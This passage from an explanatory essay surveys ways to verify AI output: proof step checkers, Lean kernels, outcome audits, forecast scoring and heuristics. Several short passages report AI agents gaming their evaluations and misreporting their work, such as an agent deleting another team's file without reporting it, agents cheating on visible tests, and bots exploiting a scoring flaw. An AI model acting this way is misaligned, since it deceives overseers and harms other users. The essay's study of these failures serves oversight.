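| Checker | Type | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Language model judge | 86.5 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model judge | 83.4 | 85.7 |
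| gpt-oss-120B | Language model judge | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Language model judge | 70.6 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Language model judge | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Trained step scorer | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained step scorer | 55.8 | 66.8 |

A trained step scorer is a model that gives each step a number instead of a written judgement. Developers use these scorers to choose among several solutions and sometimes as a reward in training. Pandit and colleagues attribute the scorers' weakness to learning to predict whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer. This differs from predicting whether the step is valid, since the invalid line 4 × 3 = 14 in the pen calculation still led to the correct change.

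The weaker judges mostly failed by passing nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, a judge from ByteDance, passed the step without mentioning the leap. More reasoning before each verdict helped considerably, but a majority vote among several quick verdicts from the same model did not.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This could be a reason for overseers not to let a model check its own work. But GPT-5 also caught its smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

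In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write proofs in a simple logical notation that a program can check. The models often made inferences that they rejected when shown them on their own. This is a good reason to show a checker one step at a time, together with the accepted claims it depends on.

IneqMath and Hard2Verify measured models from 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to how well the best models now write proofs. On a basic proof-writing task in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's 2026 report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 35 percent, but no model solved the hardest tasks. By November 2026, AI systems had helped prove some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

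### What small error rates do to a long trace

A checker that does well on single steps can do much worse on whole solutions. Suppose every solution has 20 steps and 1 percent of all steps are bad. The checker catches 80 percent of bad steps and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones, and the overseer rejects any solution with a flagged step. If all these errors are independent, the results follow from three calculations:

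- A solution is fully valid with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.
- A fully valid solution gets through with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so the overseer rejects a third of them.
- Any one step gets through with probability 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.9722, so a whole solution gets through with probability 0.9722²⁰, or about 57 percent.

For 1,000 solutions, that gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
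|---|---|---|---|
| Fully valid | 546 | 272 | 818 |
| Flawed | 23 | 159 | 182 |
| Total | 569 | 431 | 1,000 |

The audit reduces the share of flawed solutions from 18 percent to about 4 percent (23 of 569) among accepted solutions. It also rejects 272 valid solutions, which make up 63 percent of all rejections. A flag is therefore a reason to recheck the step, but it doesn't prove that the solution is flawed.

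The better improvement depends on whether accepting flawed solutions or rejecting valid ones does more harm. A checker that caught 95 percent of bad steps would reduce the flawed share of accepted solutions to about 1 percent, but it would still reject a third of the valid ones. Halving the false flags would reduce that loss to 18 percent and leave the flawed share at about 4 percent. Length has the largest effect, since with 100 steps and the original checker, only 6 percent of solutions would be accepted, and about 19 percent of those would be flawed.

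A checker's errors are rarely independent in practice. Pandit and colleagues report scores from which one can calculate that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 78 percent of bad steps and wrongly flagged about 12 percent of good ones. The solutions averaged nine steps, so if the false flags were independent, fewer than a third of the fully valid solutions would have passed, but at least 80 percent did. Most of the false flags must have fallen on good steps in solutions that also contained bad ones, where they do less harm. But missed errors can cluster too, and running a checker again won't help if it misses a certain kind of mistake every time.

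### What a proof assistant guarantees

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The error spread between papers in the same way that the errors ARES looks for spread between lines. The three withdrawals reflect only errors that came to light within a day, so three in 722 isn't the collection's error rate.

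None of the three came with code for Lean, a proof assistant, though Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the manuscripts did. In a proof assistant, people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and a component called the kernel checks every inference against the basic rules of logic. Proofs start from a few axioms and can use any theorem that the kernel has already accepted, including the nearly 300,000 in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The kernel therefore carries out the third stage of a step audit in full, without estimating how well a step is supported. If an author skips a step that seems obvious, the proof fails until someone supplies it.

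Formalizing a proof used to be extremely laborious. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Checking a proof as large as the Fermat one still takes powerful hardware. The Xena post describes running out of memory on it and needing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

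The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI help, that the kernel accepted. So did nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one expression, and a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a short proof of the bug, and nanoda's bug already had a fix.

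People who work on proof assistants disagree about how much a second checker adds. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote just after the Collatz episode that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specializing in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using independent checkers, as long as they are up to date.

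A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean's developers therefore also made a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bugs. Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

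### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A correct kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof and the result would look like a success.

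An expert can spot a mistake in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 crucial lines. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in the classification. Some code also omits the paper's main theorem, as it did for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more.

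The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty argument. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, because the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. If they are right, the theorem can still be true and the Lean proof correct, but nobody has formally checked the argument in the paper. An overseer who receives a trace and a formal proof should treat them as two separate arguments.

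This problem is usually worse outside mathematics. Even if someone wrote the argument for a pneumonia diagnosis in a formal language, most of the doubt would be about the premises on X-rays and disease, which a kernel can't check.

### A verified proof that people are still trying to understand

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code ran to about 17 million lines.

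The formal statement was unusually safe. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published it more than a year earlier as part of Mathlib, and specialists had examined it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

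- The statement in Mathlib is correct.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several independent checkers, including con-leche, accept the proof.

A Lean proof can also pass the checker by assuming its conclusion as a new axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by listing every axiom that the main theorems use and finding only Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein (2026) got the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had helped to find the proof. This is less of a concern because the checkers are ordinary programs and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone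 can repeat the work.

So within about a day, mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could have read the proof in that time. They could say why they trusted the checkers, as computational reliabilism requires, even if they couldn't yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

Explaining the proof is taking longer. On November 22, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems and meant to present the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the Lean proof of only about 76,000 lines that also passed every check. Someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true can rely on it now, but a mathematician who hopes to use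 the proof's ideas on another problem first needs an explanation of them.

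## Measuring reliability from results

Most answers from AI systems don't come with a proof that a computer can check. A hospital that wants to rely on an AI system to read chest X-rays, for example, has to find out how often the system is right. An outcome audit does this in five stages:

1. Fix the reference class. Before anyone looks at results, the hospital writes down exactly which system it is testing and on which cases, such as X-rays of adults in its emergency department.
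2. Sample the cases. The hospital draws 400 X-rays at random from that class. The clearest images in the archive would give a success rate for a different and easier class.
3. Obtain the truth independently. Two radiologists diagnose each patient from later scans and tests. They don't see the system's answer, because it might sway them.
4. Score the answers by a rule chosen in advance. The rule has to cover awkward cases, such as a refusal to answer or a patient on whom the radiologists disagree.
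5. State the uncertainty. If the system is right about 380 of the 400 X-rays, its measured accuracy is 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 92 to 97 percent. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time.

The calculation in the last stage assumes that the cases are independent. The hospital may learn little more from ten X-rays of the same patient than from one.

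### How the mix of cases changes the score

Suppose a system is right on all easy cases and 80 percent of hard ones. If 5 percent of cases are hard, its accuracy is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. If half are hard, its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, so the same system makes mistakes ten times as often.

A confidence interval allows for luck in drawing the sample but not for a change in the cases. If the system gets 990 of 1,000 cases right at the first hospital, the interval runs from about 98.2 to 99.5 percent, and the second hospital's 90 percent is far outside it. This is the generality problem in practice, and the class that matters to an overseer is the class of cases the system will face.

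Auditors can report accuracy on easy and hard cases separately, so that each hospital can combine the two figures using its own mix. But a random sample of 1,000 cases from the first hospital would contain only about 50 hard ones. If the system got 40 of those right, its accuracy on hard cases could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent, so the second hospital could expect an overall accuracy between about 83 and 94 percent. To narrow that range, auditors can test more hard cases and weight the results to match each hospital's mix.

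They also have to define "hard" cases by something visible beforehand, such as a blurred image or a second lung disease. If they label cases after seeing the answers, they may end up calling a case "hard" just because the system got it wrong.

### When a test finds no failures

Surgeons sometimes report a series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication missing from a series can still happen. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

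The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would have less than a 5 percent chance.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to establish the truth in each case, the 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours of expert time. A single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. A developer who changes the model has to start again or argue that the old results still apply.

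Testing before release can easily miss rare, severe failures. Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases and handles a million cases a year, or about 100 fatal mistakes a year. A test on 1,000 cases would still show no fatal mistakes about 90 percent of the time. An overseer who needs disasters to be very rare usually can't establish that by counting results before release, and also needs other evidence, such as an argument for why the system can't fail in that way.

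The count also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If a check catches only half of all failures, n cases with no detected failures put the bound at 6/n. Some failures would also happen without the system. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such problems in a group like this even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

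Even a tiny failure rate can matter when what a system looks for is rarer still. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test that had given no false positives in 13,000 uses, for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives false positives, a patient who tests positive certainly has the condition. If it gives one in 13,000 uses, the patient has only a 4.9 percent chance of having it, because false positives would outnumber real cases by about 19 to 1. An overseer faces the same problem when an AI monitor that has never raised a false alarm reports its first case of sabotage.

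Using the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 here would lower the patient's estimated chance of having the condition to 1.7 percent, and a doctor might wrongly dismiss a real case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in further calculations. There is no neutral estimate to use instead. Two common ways of expressing complete ignorance about the rate give estimates of about 1/n and 1/(2n) after n clean trials, which put the patient's chance at 4.9 or 9.4 percent. The paper advises using everything known about the test, including how it works and how similar tests have done. This is sensible, but the estimate then no longer rests on results alone.

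### Scoring forecasts

Judging by results works best in forecasting. Events settle the questions regardless of what the forecaster thought, and the answer to a question about next month can't be in a model's training data. The reasoning behind a forecast is also hard to judge on its own.

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80 percent was good, so scorers average over many questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. Each rainy day scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each dry day scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Saying 100 percent every day would have scored 0.20 and saying 50 percent would have scored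 0.25, so the score penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters. Its spring 2026 tournament is a good example of an outcome audit. The organisers asked the bots 327 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and scored 297 of them. They chose the professionals' questions at random from each week's list and hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. They picked the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, because otherwise some bots would have been picked through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

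Metaculus compares the two teams with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. When an event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the professionals'. If b is 60 percent and p is 75 percent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. The table shows how far ahead the professionals finished, using the later figures in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

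| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

On yes/no questions, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did, for example 61 percent instead of 50 percent. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3 percent more, which is negligible.

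A tie between these teams doesn't show that they are equally good. In spring, they shared only 99 scored questions, and the 95 percent interval ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. The tie also involved only ten bots, selected from a much larger field. In summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. An ordinary chatbot may not forecast as well as the best ten.

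The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, supports the same conclusion. It found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Also, a system that sees the market's current price can do well on market questions by giving a forecast close to that price. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence of how people and AI systems compare, because both answered the same questions in the same season.

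### When good results are misleading

Outcome audits don't work if the outcomes are known too late. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system on its main leaderboard, which is a tolerable delay. But by the time anyone can score a forecast about 2050, the model that made it will be long out of use. Sometimes no one ever learns whether a prediction was right. If doctors treat a patient because a system predicted a heart attack, and no heart attack follows, they can't tell whether the treatment prevented it or the prediction was wrong.

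A model may also have seen the test questions and their answers in training, in which case a high score partly measures memory. The best protection is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but kept private. Each system had one attempt at each problem, and about 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Such problems are scarce, so the tests are small. Even a perfect score on ten problems would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence, by an exact calculation that replaces the rule of three, which is too rough for so few trials.

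A flaw in the scoring rule can reward something other than accuracy. Metaculus had set up some questions about whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, as if fractions were possible. Some bot makers put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasts. People couldn't easily do the same because they had to enter forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converted these questions to a format that removed the advantage. Its software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so the bots' worst numerical forecasts never count against them. An auditor should check whether any cases are missing from the scores, because these may be the failures that matter most.

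AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, can also get the required result without doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. Auditors who measured only the free space would have recorded a success. The example comes from the security company Gray Swan, whose tests in December 2026 found that some models cheat in fewer than 1 percent of runs and others in more than half. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data.

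Telling agents that only the result counts may encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and a third of them cheated in the first round.

Cheating can make a measurement useless. METR (2026), an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twenty times higher if it counted cheating attempts as successes instead of failures. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its staff read records of test runs by hand before publishing any capability score. An overseer who tests agents should do the same for at least a sample of successes. This goes beyond auditing outcomes alone, but it is much less work than checking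 every step for validity, because the reader only has to check whether the agent did the task within the rules.

### Checking forecasts before the truth arrives

Before an outcome is known, an overseer can test whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance of winning the same election. A bettor who trusted both forecasts would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins. Buying a ticket on each candidate would cost $1.20 and return at most $1, so the bettor would lose at least 20 cents whoever won. The overseer can therefore tell, even years before the election, that at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

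Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten checks. The simplest, negation, requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 1. A more demanding check uses conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

If a model gives a bill a 60 percent chance of passing the lower house, and a 50 percent chance of becoming law if it passes, it should give a 30 percent chance that both happen. The researchers asked for each forecast separately and measured inconsistency in two ways, one based on the profit a bettor could guarantee.

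They then tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They asked forecasters built on eight language models about events that happened after the models' training data ended, so they could also calculate Brier scores. In the table, 1 would mean that inconsistency and the Brier score rise exactly together, and 0 would mean no relationship. Ranges show the results from the two measures of inconsistency.

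| What predicts the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| Conditional probability check | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps because passing it takes a coherent picture of how events depend on each other. The negation check failed on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were slightly less accurate. The combined checks predicted accuracy better than the exam did, so they seem to measure more than general ability. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a small set of forecasters, all from 2024, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent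 and more accurate. The correlations are also evidence only that consistency helps to rank forecasters, not that it measures how accurate any one of them is.

Overseers can't get better forecasts just by enforcing consistency. The researchers built a system that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation check perfectly, though its answers carry no information. Like a valid argument from false premises, a consistent set of forecasts can be entirely wrong. A failed check is therefore stronger evidence of unreliability than a passed check is of reliability, and a pass is weakest as evidence when the developer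 has trained the model on the same checks.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on questions whose answers will be known by 2028. Researchers can then test whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead as well as it did over a few months.

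## Judging when a simple rule will beat a formal method

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether a consistent method that uses all the evidence must beat a rule of thumb. Their results bear on whether an overseer should let an AI system keep using a shortcut that gets good results or require a more formal method. A hospital might face a similar choice if a rule based on two symptoms has sorted its emergency patients well so far. It could keep the rule or replace it with a statistical model that uses the whole medical record.

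### Simon, Kahneman and Tversky, and Gigerenzer

Economists in the 1950s usually modelled people as if they chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Herbert Simon objected that nobody has the information or the computing power to do this. Even in chess, an exact calculation would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. Someone selling a car might accept the first offer above £5,000. Simon also thought that nobody can judge such a rule without looking at the environment where it is used, comparing the mind and its environment to the two blades of a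 pair of scissors.

In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to compare people's judgements with the answers from logic and probability theory. In one of their problems, 85 percent of a city's cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness to an accident says the cab involved was blue, and a court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41 percent. The most common answer was 80 percent, which ignores how rare blue cabs are. Tversky and Kahneman attributed many errors of this kind to heuristics.

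Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues challenged this programme in the 1990s. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024), a main participant in the dispute, argues that Tversky and Kahneman often marked people against the wrong standard or gave them problems that left out something important. In one of their experiments, participants read that someone had picked a personal description at random from a pool of engineers and lawyers, but the researchers had made the description up. When Gigerenzer's group let participants draw descriptions from a real urn, they mostly stopped ignoring the proportions in the pool.

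Gigerenzer also makes the bolder claim that a heuristic can be more accurate than a formal method that has the same information and more. This claim matters more to an overseer.

### Small worlds and uncertainty

Gigerenzer follows Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, in distinguishing small worlds from other situations. In a small world, someone can list every possible future state and every consequence of each action. Roulette is a small world with known probabilities. Someone playing with loaded dice doesn't know the probabilities but can still list the outcomes, so they can use Bayesian updating.

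A company launching a new product can't list everything that might happen, so it has no complete set of outcomes whose probabilities could add up to 1. Gigerenzer reserves the word "uncertainty" for situations like this. Savage's example was planning a picnic. Other problems are well defined but too large to solve exactly. There are more ways to tour 61 towns than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so nobody can find the shortest route by checking them all.

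Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that the axioms of rational choice have authority only in small worlds. Outside them, he would judge a method by its accuracy, its speed and how little information it needs, a standard he compares to Goldman's reliabilism. His argument is a good reason to distrust any claim that a method is optimal for an open-ended problem. But a formal method that simplifies the world can still predict it well, so only a test can show whether a simple rule will do better.

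### How take-the-best works

The most studied heuristic is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in 1996. It answers questions about which of two things has more of something, using cues, which are facts that help to predict the answer. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, apply it to homelessness in 50 American cities. Here are two of the cities with the three best cues, where 1 means that the cue points to more homelessness:

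| Cue, best first | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 0 | 0 |
| Has few vacant homes | 1 | 0 |
| Has a warm climate | 0 | 1 |

Take-the-best works as follows:

1. Rank the cues by validity. A cue's validity is R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives in pairs where it separates the two cities. Rent control has a validity of 0.90, so when only one of two cities had rent control, that city had more homelessness 90 percent of the time.
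2. Compare the cities on the best cue. Neither has rent control, so go to the next cue.
3. Stop at the first cue on which they differ. Chicago has few vacant homes and New Orleans doesn't.
4. Choose the city that this cue favours, which is Chicago.

The answer is right, since Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New Orleans had 2,671. The rule does not use climate, which would have pointed to New Orleans. But it wrongly picks New York, which had 5,024 per million, over Chicago because only New York has rent control.

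A weighted sum uses every cue. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, Chicago scores 2 and New Orleans scores 1, so the sum also picks Chicago. With these weights, the sum agrees with take-the-best on every possible pair of cities. The first cue on which two cities differ gives one of them a lead equal to that cue's weight, and the cues below it can't overcome that lead, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory.

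With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two methods can give different answers. Suppose one city has only rent control, while another has few vacant homes and a warm climate. Take-the-best picks the first city, but the weighted sum picks the second, by 4 to 3.

Even with these weights, the two methods agree on many pairs. If one city has rent control and a warm climate, and the other has neither but has few vacant homes, both methods pick the first. The first city's running total down the list of cues (1, 1, 2) is never lower than the second's (0, 1, 1), so any weights that don't increase down the list will favour the first city or give a tie. The methods also always agree when one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one.

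Özgür Şimşek examined 51 real data sets, in fields from biology to business, to see how often at least one of these conditions holds. In half of the data sets, at least one held for 90 percent or more of the pairs. So take-the-best often gives the same answer as a weighted sum with much less work, though that shared answer can be wrong.

### Why ignoring information can improve predictions

Agreement explains how a heuristic can equal a linear model, but not how it can win. Gigerenzer's explanation is the bias-variance argument, which comes from statistics. Suppose a clinic wants to predict how many patients will come in on a certain kind of day, and the long-run average for such days is 20. Imagine that the clinic could draw many different samples of past records, fit a forecasting method to each sample, and compare the forecasts. The method's expected squared error has three parts:

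error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the method's average forecast and the true average. Variance measures how much the forecasts change from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in patient numbers that no method can predict.

Suppose the formal method's forecasts average 21, with a standard deviation of 3, and a simple rule's forecasts average 22, with a standard deviation of 1. The actual numbers average 20, with a standard deviation of 2. Squaring each method's average error and the standard deviations gives the first two rows of the table. The last two rows assume that the clinic has ten times as much data, which cuts each method's variance to a tenth.

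| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal method, little data | 1 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| Simple rule, little data | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Formal method, ample data | 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Simple rule, ample data | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 8.1 |

With little data, the simple rule predicts better even though its average forecast is further from the truth. The formal method has more quantities to estimate, so it fits accidents of the sample as if they were real patterns (overfitting). With ample data, these accidents average out, and the formal method predicts better because it has less bias. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the two methods tie when the clinic has about 2.7 times its original data, since 1 + 9/k = 4 + 1/k when k = 8/3.

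### Tests against formal methods

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran the best-known tests, on 20 prediction problems, including which of two houses sold for more, which professor earned more and which Chicago high school had more dropouts. Each problem had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers fitted each method to a random half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

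| Method | Average cues used | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying (count the cues in favour, with equal weights) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues tried in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell 9 points on new cases, compared with 4 for take-the-best. Take-the-best was only slightly more accurate than regression on the new cases, but it used less than a third of the information.

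A test on German cities shows that the heuristic itself can overfit. Nine cues can be checked in 362,880 possible orders. Researchers found the order that worked best on half of the cities, but it predicted the other half less well than the simple ranking by validity. However, the most elaborate competing method, a Bayesian network that estimates how the cues depend on each other, beat take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average across the 20 problems.

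These tests all divided a fixed collection of objects at random, so the new cases came from the same population as the old ones. Gigerenzer himself describes sampling from a stable population as a minimal form of uncertainty. The results therefore support using simple rules when samples are small much more strongly than they support using them when conditions change unexpectedly.

Investment is a harder test, because markets change. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, with versions of mean-variance optimization, a method for finding the best balance between return and risk. Optimization needs estimates of each asset's average return, how much each return varies and how each pair of returns moves together. For 25 assets, it needs 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates, while 1/N needs none.

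"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" tested 14 models on seven data sets against 1/N, the rule of dividing money equally among N assets. None was consistently better than 1/N in risk-adjusted returns or the amount of trading required. The paper estimated that optimization would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets and about 6,000 with 50, while analysts typically use 120. Optimization can still win in some cases, though people sometimes describe the result as a victory for 1/N. A version that minimizes risk alone significantly beat 1/N on one of the seven data sets.

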